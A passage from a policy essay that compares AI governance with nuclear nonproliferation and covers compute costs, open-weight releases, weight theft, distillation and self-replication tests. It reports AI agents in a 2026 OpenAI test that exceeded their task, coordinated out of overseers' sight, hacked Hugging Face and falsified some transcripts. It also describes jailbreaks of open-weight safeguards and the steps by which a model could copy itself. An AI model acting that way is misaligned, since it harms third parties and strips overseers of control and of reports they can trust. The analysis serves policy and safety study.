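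A simple model shows what an advantage of that size is worth. Suppose that the leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, and that the follower's own compute grows by a factor *h* each year. The follower matches the leader's current model after:

delay in years = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g* × *h*)

If *R* is 10 and the follower's compute grows fivefold a year, as the leading developers' does, the delay is about 10 months when *g* is 3 and 8 months when *g* is 6. If export controls stopped the follower's compute from growing at all, the delay would be 25 months when *g* is 3 and 15 months when *g* is 6, so even perfect controls would add only 7 to 15 months. The model ignores the share of compute that developers use to serve customers. It also ignores imitation, which would shorten all these delays.

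A government worried about a military rival may only need to delay the rival's access to each new model. With terrorists, the concern is closer to a fixed level of capability, because an older model may give them all the help they need.

The fear that autonomous AI could supplant humans also implies a fixed threshold of capability. A system could outcompete humans once its abilities exceeded theirs by enough, and human abilities hardly change from year to year, so a system past that threshold would be a threat even if it was three years out of date. As reaching the threshold became cheaper, chip controls would eventually stop preventing it, and safety would depend on whether developers had learned to control such systems by then.

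One reply is that the leaders' stronger AI could protect everyone against weaker systems that escape. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* relies on a similar idea when it expects the leading developers to have countermeasures ready. The danger of a given capability would then depend on how it compares with the leaders' systems. But this assumes that the leaders can control their own more capable systems, which people who fear a successor doubt.

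A halt would make the problem harder. If every leading developer stopped at the same level, they would gain nothing more from the performance effect, while the access effect would keep bringing that level within reach of others. The safety margin would shrink each year, which is why the draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. After a halt, the cost would probably fall more slowly than estimated, since all the estimates come from years when spending on research and compute was growing quickly. There would also be no new leading models to imitate, and developers would lose the large training runs in which they test new ideas.

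### Why cheaper enrichment did not produce many more bombs

Nuclear policy has already lasted through one large fall in the cost of its scarce input, enriched uranium. Gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in succession, was the main way to enrich uranium until centrifuges replaced it. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each unit of separative work, and a modern centrifuge uses about 50. To make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, a diffusion plant would draw an average of 1.3 megawatts, and a centrifuge plant less than 30 kilowatts. Diffusion was also impractical on a small scale. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge filled a building half a mile long, whereas a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit in a building the size of a supermarket.

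Centrifuges went into commercial use in the 1970s. Of the three countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since 1970 and kept them, only Pakistan made its first bombs with uranium from centrifuges. India and North Korea used plutonium, although North Korea built centrifuges later. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from A. Q. Khan's network but gave up its programme in 2003 without producing any enriched uranium for a weapon. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have enriched uranium in centrifuges for years without building a bomb.

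Enrichment was only one obstacle to building a bomb. Centrifuges did not reduce the other deterrents, such as sanctions and the loss of allies, and many of the governments best able to use them did not want the weapon. Governments that did want it still needed years of practice to keep thousands of centrifuges spinning without breaking.

The fall in the cost of enrichment was also limited. Centrifuges cut the electricity needed to enrich uranium about 50-fold over several decades but did not change the amount of uranium in a bomb. If the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling 3-fold a year, the total reduction will pass 50-fold in less than four years and keep growing.

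Some of the protections against nuclear proliferation carry over poorly to AI. As enrichment became cheaper, nonproliferation came to depend more on governments not wanting the bomb, but governments and companies that would never seek a nuclear weapon want the most capable AI they can get. Sanctions and alliances work on governments, and would have much less influence over the thousands of organisations that could afford a $1.6 million training run.

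West Germany and Japan held back from building nuclear weapons because they judged that a bomb would not make them safer. Potential builders of a sufficiently capable AI system could show similar restraint if they came to believe that they would lose control of it and so could not use it. But as costs fall, more people can build such a system and would need to share that belief, and one builder who doubts it may be enough to cause the harm.

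## The copying of models and know-how

The most expensive thing an AI developer makes is a trained model, which is a file. A newcomer who copies that file can skip even low-cost training.

Unlike model weights, enriched uranium cannot be copied. Enriching a second 25 kilograms takes as much work as enriching the first, and a theft leaves a gap in the accounts that inspectors can find. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example costs about $140 million, but a copy of the resulting weights costs little more than the disk that holds it. Someone who steals weights leaves the original file in place, so the bookkeeping at the core of IAEA safeguards cannot detect the theft.

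Models and the knowledge behind them spread when developers publish weights, thieves steal them, competitors train new models on an existing model's answers, or researchers adopt one another's published methods.

### Published weights

The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai needed two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

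Z.ai cannot undo that decision. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) that a developer loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights.

The safeguards trained into the model remain, but they are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar gaps in the previous version. In its *Assessment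 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help build an attack when the request did not sound malicious. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

Z.ai's licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). A criminal running a private copy can ignore this requirement. People could still copy capable models if one company stopped publishing its weights, because at least seven Chinese developers publish the weights of such models, according to *Red Lines* (2026).

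AISI also lists reasons to publish model weights. Users can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change. Some safety research is also impossible without the weights.

### Stolen weights and secrets

No leading developer has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of its best model. The closest court case concerns know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

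Weights are harder to smuggle out than documents because the file is so large. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, which take up about 744 gigabytes at one byte each. A fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could send that in ten minutes. If the developer capped unexplained outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the transfer would take nearly nine days, which would give security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic for this reason. An employee with a portable drive could avoid the limit, so a developer also has to control who can reach the machines.

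Scher does not expect company security to withstand a well-resourced state. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights listed 38 ways to attack them, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery. Governments do not leave the security of nuclear material to the owner's judgment. A convention in force since 1987 sets standards for guarding the material in international transport, and an amendment in force since 2016 extends them to plants and storage. No treaty requires anything similar for weights.

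### Training on another model's answers

A developer can learn a great deal from a model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

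In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba allegedly used to train three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's.

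In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar charges against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. China rejected the charges as "unfounded accusations" and said the technique was common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

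How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for the model's quality is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been building such models for longer than almost anyone. The volume of exchanges also suggests a limit to what distillation can supply. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 0.3 trillion tokens, whereas DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for the main training run of V3. Distillation can therefore replace much of the costly data for the later stages of training, but a developer still needs chips for the main run unless it starts from someone else's open weights.

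Companies can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning and checking who their customers are. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but gave up and targeted a weaker one. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers can also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Copying also happens in the other direction. The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with several models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

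### Published research

Moonshot's engineers wrote that the design of Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had described in detail seven months earlier. Moonshot made the model larger and changed some proportions, but did not have to rediscover the design. Published methods also help small teams. DeepSeek published its method for training models to reason in January 2025, and within days researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect, though not DeepSeek's R1 itself, in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles, at a reported cost of about $30.

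Governments could order developers to keep such methods secret. Scher cites the American Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone thinks of it. This "born secret" rule has been hard to enforce even for bombs. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Scher also notes that the secrets behind better AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to protect. An engineer can remember them and take them to a new job.

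### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

| Measured by | Published | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | Best available | about 3 months |
| CAISI, general ability | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | Best available since January | 4 months |
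| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability / hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 / 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the leading models by an average of 8 points on its index of general ability since January 2026, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on multi-step attacks against several simulated networks, and open-weight models came closer to the leading models on the short tasks. The lag in AISI's tests was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then shrank. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which dates the latest hacking result to 16 October, gives no sign that the lag has kept shrinking.

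The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the gap may look larger than it is when outside companies run open-weight models badly for testers. In the CAISI results, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 42 percent against 78 on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain the difference. Even doubled, all the estimates are far shorter than the years a state needs to produce its first fissile material.

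### One server or a thousand

Supporters of chip controls can correctly reply that weights are useless without chips to run them, but the number of chips needed depends on the use.

Every parameter of GLM-5.3 has to be in fast memory, although the model uses only about 40 billion of them for each token it writes. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so one server with eight of these chips can hold the 744-gigabyte model with memory to spare. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the server would cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. KIberblick reports that a compressed version needs at least 217 gigabytes, or two H200s, though heavy compression usually makes a model worse. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on rented H200s and newer chips, as any other customer could.

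Many crimes require only a single server. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to break fully into a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the open models finished the attack, even though no defenders were watching the network. A more worrying result came from Epoch AI, which found that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

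A government that wanted to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces would need far more chips. So would the developer imagined by Hendrycks and colleagues, with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If one eight-chip server could run 50 copies, a figure chosen only for illustration, 10,000 copies would need 1,600 chips, and many more to run at 100 times human speed. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely someone with copied weights can use them, though estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China are far higher than 1,600. The controls do very little to stop a small group from breaking into a hospital's computers.

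### What stolen bomb designs were worth

Nuclear know-how has leaked repeatedly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. In the meantime it had to find uranium, build a reactor to make plutonium, and extract the metal. The reactor started only in 1948. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

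In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment company. He left for Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about the firms that made the parts. Even so, Pakistan did not enrich enough uranium for a bomb until about the first half of the 1980s. Khan's network later sold Libya centrifuge equipment that came with a warhead design. Investigators also found electronic drawings of a more compact warhead on computers belonging to his Swiss associates. The Swiss government destroyed its copies, but nobody could be sure there were no others.

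A thief with a stolen bomb design still needs fissile material, whereas stolen weights already contain the result of training, which is the expensive step. Stolen research methods are more like the bomb design, because they save time but the newcomer still has to get the chips and do the training.

### Encryption and spyware

Governments have also tried to control software directly. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally limited exported products to 40-bit keys. A French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days in 1995. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet, then dropped the case. The rules treated printed books differently from software, so his supporters printed the program's source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them back into a computer.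 The government had removed most of the restrictions by 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, which left their visitors open to attack.

The encryption case is less decisive than critics sometimes suggest. Programmers could easily write strong encryption from published mathematics, but building a frontier model takes a large training run. A ban on exporting unpublished weights would therefore restrict something foreigners could not easily make. Once a developer has published the weights, the two cases are much alike.

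Scher considers the 2013 control on "intrusion software" the closest precedent for many governments jointly controlling a category of software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 exporting countries, added tools for building and operating spyware to the list of goods its members agree to license. The main targets were companies that sold surveillance systems to repressive governments. American security researchers objected that the first US draft rule, in 2015, would also require them to seek licences to report software flaws to foreign colleagues. Members added exceptions in 2017, and the United States did not issue its own rule until 2021.

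This control gave governments some power over known companies that sell to known customers. In 2016, for example, Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team. A similar rule could cover a developer that sells its weights to a foreign government. But the Wassenaar rules exempt software in the public domain. Many of the best open-weight models also come from China, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

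### What a delay of months is worth

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most. Whether that delay matters depends on how quickly the people at risk can use it.

Anthropic tried to use such a delay. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, but gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public about five months later. Epoch AI's figures suggest the head start was longer, since they put GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But attackers can still exploit these vulnerabilities until the software's owners install fixes.

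Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable owners install a fix every *T* months. After a delay of *D* months, the share still exposed is:

(1/2)^(*D*/*T*)

| Half of owners update every | Still exposed after 5 months | Still exposed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, such as a browser | 3% | 0.1% |
| 6 months, such as office servers | 56% | 31% |
| 3 years, such as a water plant | 91% | 82% |

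The update times are only illustrative. Browser users are nearly safe after five months, while water plants are still exposed after ten, so a longer delay helps the middle group most. For slow updaters, money for repairs would help more than a few extra months of secrecy.

Others gain different things from the same delay. A company with the best model can earn a great deal in five months. An army gains little unless it can put the new model into service before its rival catches up, and most armies take years to adopt software. A government worried about engineered diseases could use a few months to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but probably could not stockpile a new vaccine in that time.

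People who fear losing control of AI gain from the delay only if the leading developers use the time to learn how to control what they have already built.

### A system that copies itself

An export control depends on a person or company deciding to send something. Unlike a bomb, an AI system might move itself, by copying its own weights to another computer, and nobody would have applied for a licence or broken the terms of one.

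The UK institute tests models on the separate steps of self-replication. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In RepliBench, the version it published in April 2025, the best models handled some steps much better than others.

| Step | Best models in early 2025 | What could stop it |
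|---|---|---|
| Obtain money and computing power | Could rent cloud servers but struggled with identity checks | Cloud companies that verify customers |
| Copy the weights out | Succeeded against simple security | Limits on outgoing traffic, guarded storage |
| Start a copy elsewhere | Could often install software and spread it | Chips that run only approved models |
| Keep running | Struggled to stay in operation reliably | Operators who notice and switch off unknown work |

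These results don't mean that a model had a 60 percent chance of escaping, because the institute tested the steps mostly in isolation, in simplified computer systems with nobody trying to stop the model. It also told the models what to do, so the scores measure ability, not inclination. It judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, but those models are now out of date. AISI reported that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Hacking is one way to obtain computing power without passing an identity check. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open weights.

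Controls on transfers can still help indirectly by limiting where an escaped system could run. A copy of a model the size of GLM-5.3 needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and inspectors could use a register of chips to locate most of those servers. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unregistered, together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model. The number of places where a capable system could run also grows over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor matched frontier models from a year or less before.

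Chips that block unapproved models would eliminate more of these hiding places. Scher compares the idea to copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record, and notes that it would work only on monitored chips.

If a model's weights are public, the model does not have to steal them to copy itself. Someone who wanted to set it loose could download it, train it not to refuse requests, and tell it to spread. A government that fears this would have to determine before the weights are published whether the model could sustain itself without human help, and it would have to apply the same test to domestic and foreign developers.

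## Harm without a single event like a detonation

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that no harm from AI resembles a detonation. Some mean that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Others mean that there is no clear line between having dangerous AI and not having it, or that outsiders would not notice if a company's AI escaped. These are separate claims, and a critic may be right about only one of them.

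### Twenty-three years from Hiroshima to the treaty

Writing for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved what nuclear weapons could do. Fear of nuclear war then led governments to found the IAEA and negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI.

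Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) suggests why AI might never provide such proof. A nuclear weapon causes damage directly, whereas AI causes harm later, when many people use a released model for malicious purposes. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities is predicted to dim the sun and disrupt the climate, with effects that are uncertain and hard to trace.

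Hiroshima drew wide public attention to the bomb. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* reports that within days the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for a powerful world body to control it. *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller. Yet the Baruch Plan for international control had failed by the end of the decade.

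Hiroshima also showed governments that the bomb worked. Two weeks later Stalin set up a committee under his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. A frightening demonstration of AI could likewise persuade some governments to restrain it and others to acquire it.

The nonproliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By then five countries had tested a bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

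Concern about gradual harm helped produce an earlier treaty, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Researchers later found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in children's teeth. The public was alarmed even though doctors could not say which cancers the fallout would cause.

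A disaster can make governments consider ideas they would otherwise dismiss, but it does not make rivals agree. Critics are right that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to open governments to new ideas, but even after one, advocates of AI governance would still have to get rivals to agree.

### Having a bomb and having better AI

In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. They compare AI to engines and electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform. Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI do not level off. A government that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads, but it would probably still want a better AI model.

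Nuclear status is less clear-cut than a single detonation suggests. North Korea's first test, in 2006, released less than a tenth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and the country needed years more to build weapons it could rely on. Japan has no bomb, but it has tonnes of separated plutonium and engineers who could make weapons from it. Inspectors have to act before a state has a weapon, so they rely on thresholds that officials set on continuous scales, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 20 percent enrichment.

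Superintelligence might create a clearer threshold. Horowitz and Kahn accept that it could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a similar possibility when they argue that states would sabotage a rival's project. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence with the first atomic explosion in 1945, and examines how well the comparison fits.

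The United States gained less power from its monopoly on the bomb than one might expect. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The Americans supplied the city by air for almost a year and did not use the bomb. A superintelligence might be more useful than those bombs if it could improve itself and so widen its owner's lead. But Sebastian Mallaby suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that the contest with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on who puts AI to work across the economy.

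Rivals might also learn that a lead was decisive only after failing to catch up.

Governments could also set limits on particular abilities. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes an open letter that calls for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours, such as AI that can develop chemical weapons or replicate itself without human help. These abilities also develop gradually, as the UK's AI Security Institute found for self-replication. Governments would have to choose a cut-off, as the IAEA did, but revise it more often because the models and tests keep changing.

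### Detecting a test and detecting an escape

Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test on the other side of the world. An international network of about 300 stations, set up under the 1996 test-ban treaty, also monitors sound waves in the sea and air and samples the air for radioactive particles. The treaty has never taken effect, but the network detected all six of North Korea's tests. Detection is not perfect, and experts still disagree about whether a flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in 1979 came from a bomb.

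Nonproliferation does not depend on detecting explosions. A state that tests a bomb has already acquired one, and South Africa built six without a full-scale test. IAEA safeguards therefore track nuclear material long before anyone could make a weapon from it. The AI equivalent would be to monitor chips, training runs and the companies that carry them out, without waiting for a system to escape.

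Detecting an AI system's escape matters more than detecting a nuclear test, because an escaped system may keep doing damage until someone stops it. A real case occurred in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some of those 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

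OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another on a system that OpenAI used to distribute software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, sent two employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

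The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved the scores. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. Others refused to take part.

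The agents obtained passwords and a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May. A team inside the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Eight days later, on 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to discover the attack, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet.

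The agents went from finding leaked passwords to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in about two days. For comparison, the IAEA allows itself a month to detect the diversion of plutonium metal.

Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on 16 July, but the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible only when OpenAI disclosed it five days later. Seismologists, by contrast, can locate a nuclear test without the tester's cooperation.

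Better monitoring would probably have caught the agents. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models during training but not during the hacking tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations since April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

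In McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026), Simon Blanchette, a lecturer there, points out a weakness in American proposals for an AI "kill switch", which is that a developer has to detect an escape before it can switch anything off. OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but this didn't help while nobody was watching them.

METR's findings have limits. Its investigators relied on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says any important removals were disclosed. METR also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked, so future investigators may not be able to trust such records.

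### A warning or an engineering failure

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called it a wake-up call. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident might be the last warning we get.

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to help limit the speed of AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted only the option of a pause later, not a pause now. By contrast, an August letter from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others called for AI laboratories to give hospitals and infrastructure companies their best models, and for governments to help pay for cyberdefence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against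 AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). These measures aim at resilience and do not require limits on who can build AI.

A letter published on 13 October comes closer to the nuclear model. Its 463 signatories, from 34 countries, include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they want developers to keep models with hacking abilities off outside networks by default until there are safer ways to connect them. They also want an international body to set standards for containing these models and keep a register of failures, which it would eventually make public. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that fears about models escaping during tests had directly prompted the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

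The proposed body would set standards and keep records, as the IAEA does. Its rules would apply to the leading companies, whose models caused the incidents, but it would not limit the number of builders.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid blame. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, says in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked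 AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* that it is a mistake to call an agent reckless, because its behaviour shows how well the developer tested and contained it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also blames mistakes by engineers. In CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* he opposes keeping powerful models unreleased, because the main attacker was an unreleased model. He wants more open models, like the one he says his company used to defend itself. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it did use one in its defence.

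OpenAI's findings support much of the engineering explanation. In later tests, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. But OpenAI also found that unprompted, unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during training. Better containment would deal with the July failure, but it may not be enough if training keeps producing new ways around it.

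An engineering failure can also lead to international rules. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 resulted from a flawed reactor design and operators' errors, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Chernobyl is a closer precedent than Hiroshima for the October letter's register.

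Reports are useful only if someone can check them. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The political effect has been modest so far. In September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord with no means of enforcement, and the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's existing AI law was sufficient. An article in *Foreign Affairs*, which also appeared in Russian in Minval Politika, argues that such incidents are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to create lasting pressure for oversight.

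### The treaty that protected the ozone layer

Governments have agreed on strict controls without an event like a detonation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. This would cause more skin cancers over many decades, but nobody could trace any one of them to a particular spray can.

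The first ozone treaty, signed in March 1985, set no binding limits. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. Satellite maps of the "ozone hole" soon showed the public the danger. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

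The ozone hole is the obvious counterpart of a detonation, but its role in the Montreal Protocol is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said it had little influence on the talks because scientists could not yet explain it. Measurements from research flights that tied the hole to chlorine came out about two weeks after the signing and had a clearer effect on later decisions. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs entirely, and in 1992 they moved industrial countries' deadline up to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

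The protocol had other advantages that AI governance would lack. A few large companies made most CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986 as it worked on substitutes. AI companies have no substitute to sell in place of their best models. Scientists can also detect cheating on the protocol by sampling the air, which would not reveal a hidden training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

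The ozone record also gave governments one number that independent scientists could measure, and a theory that explained why it was falling. The register proposed in the October letter could provide something similar for AI by showing whether containment failures were becoming more frequent or more serious. But it would depend on developers reporting their own failures, including those no outsider had noticed.

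## The treaty bargain between those who have the technology and those who do not

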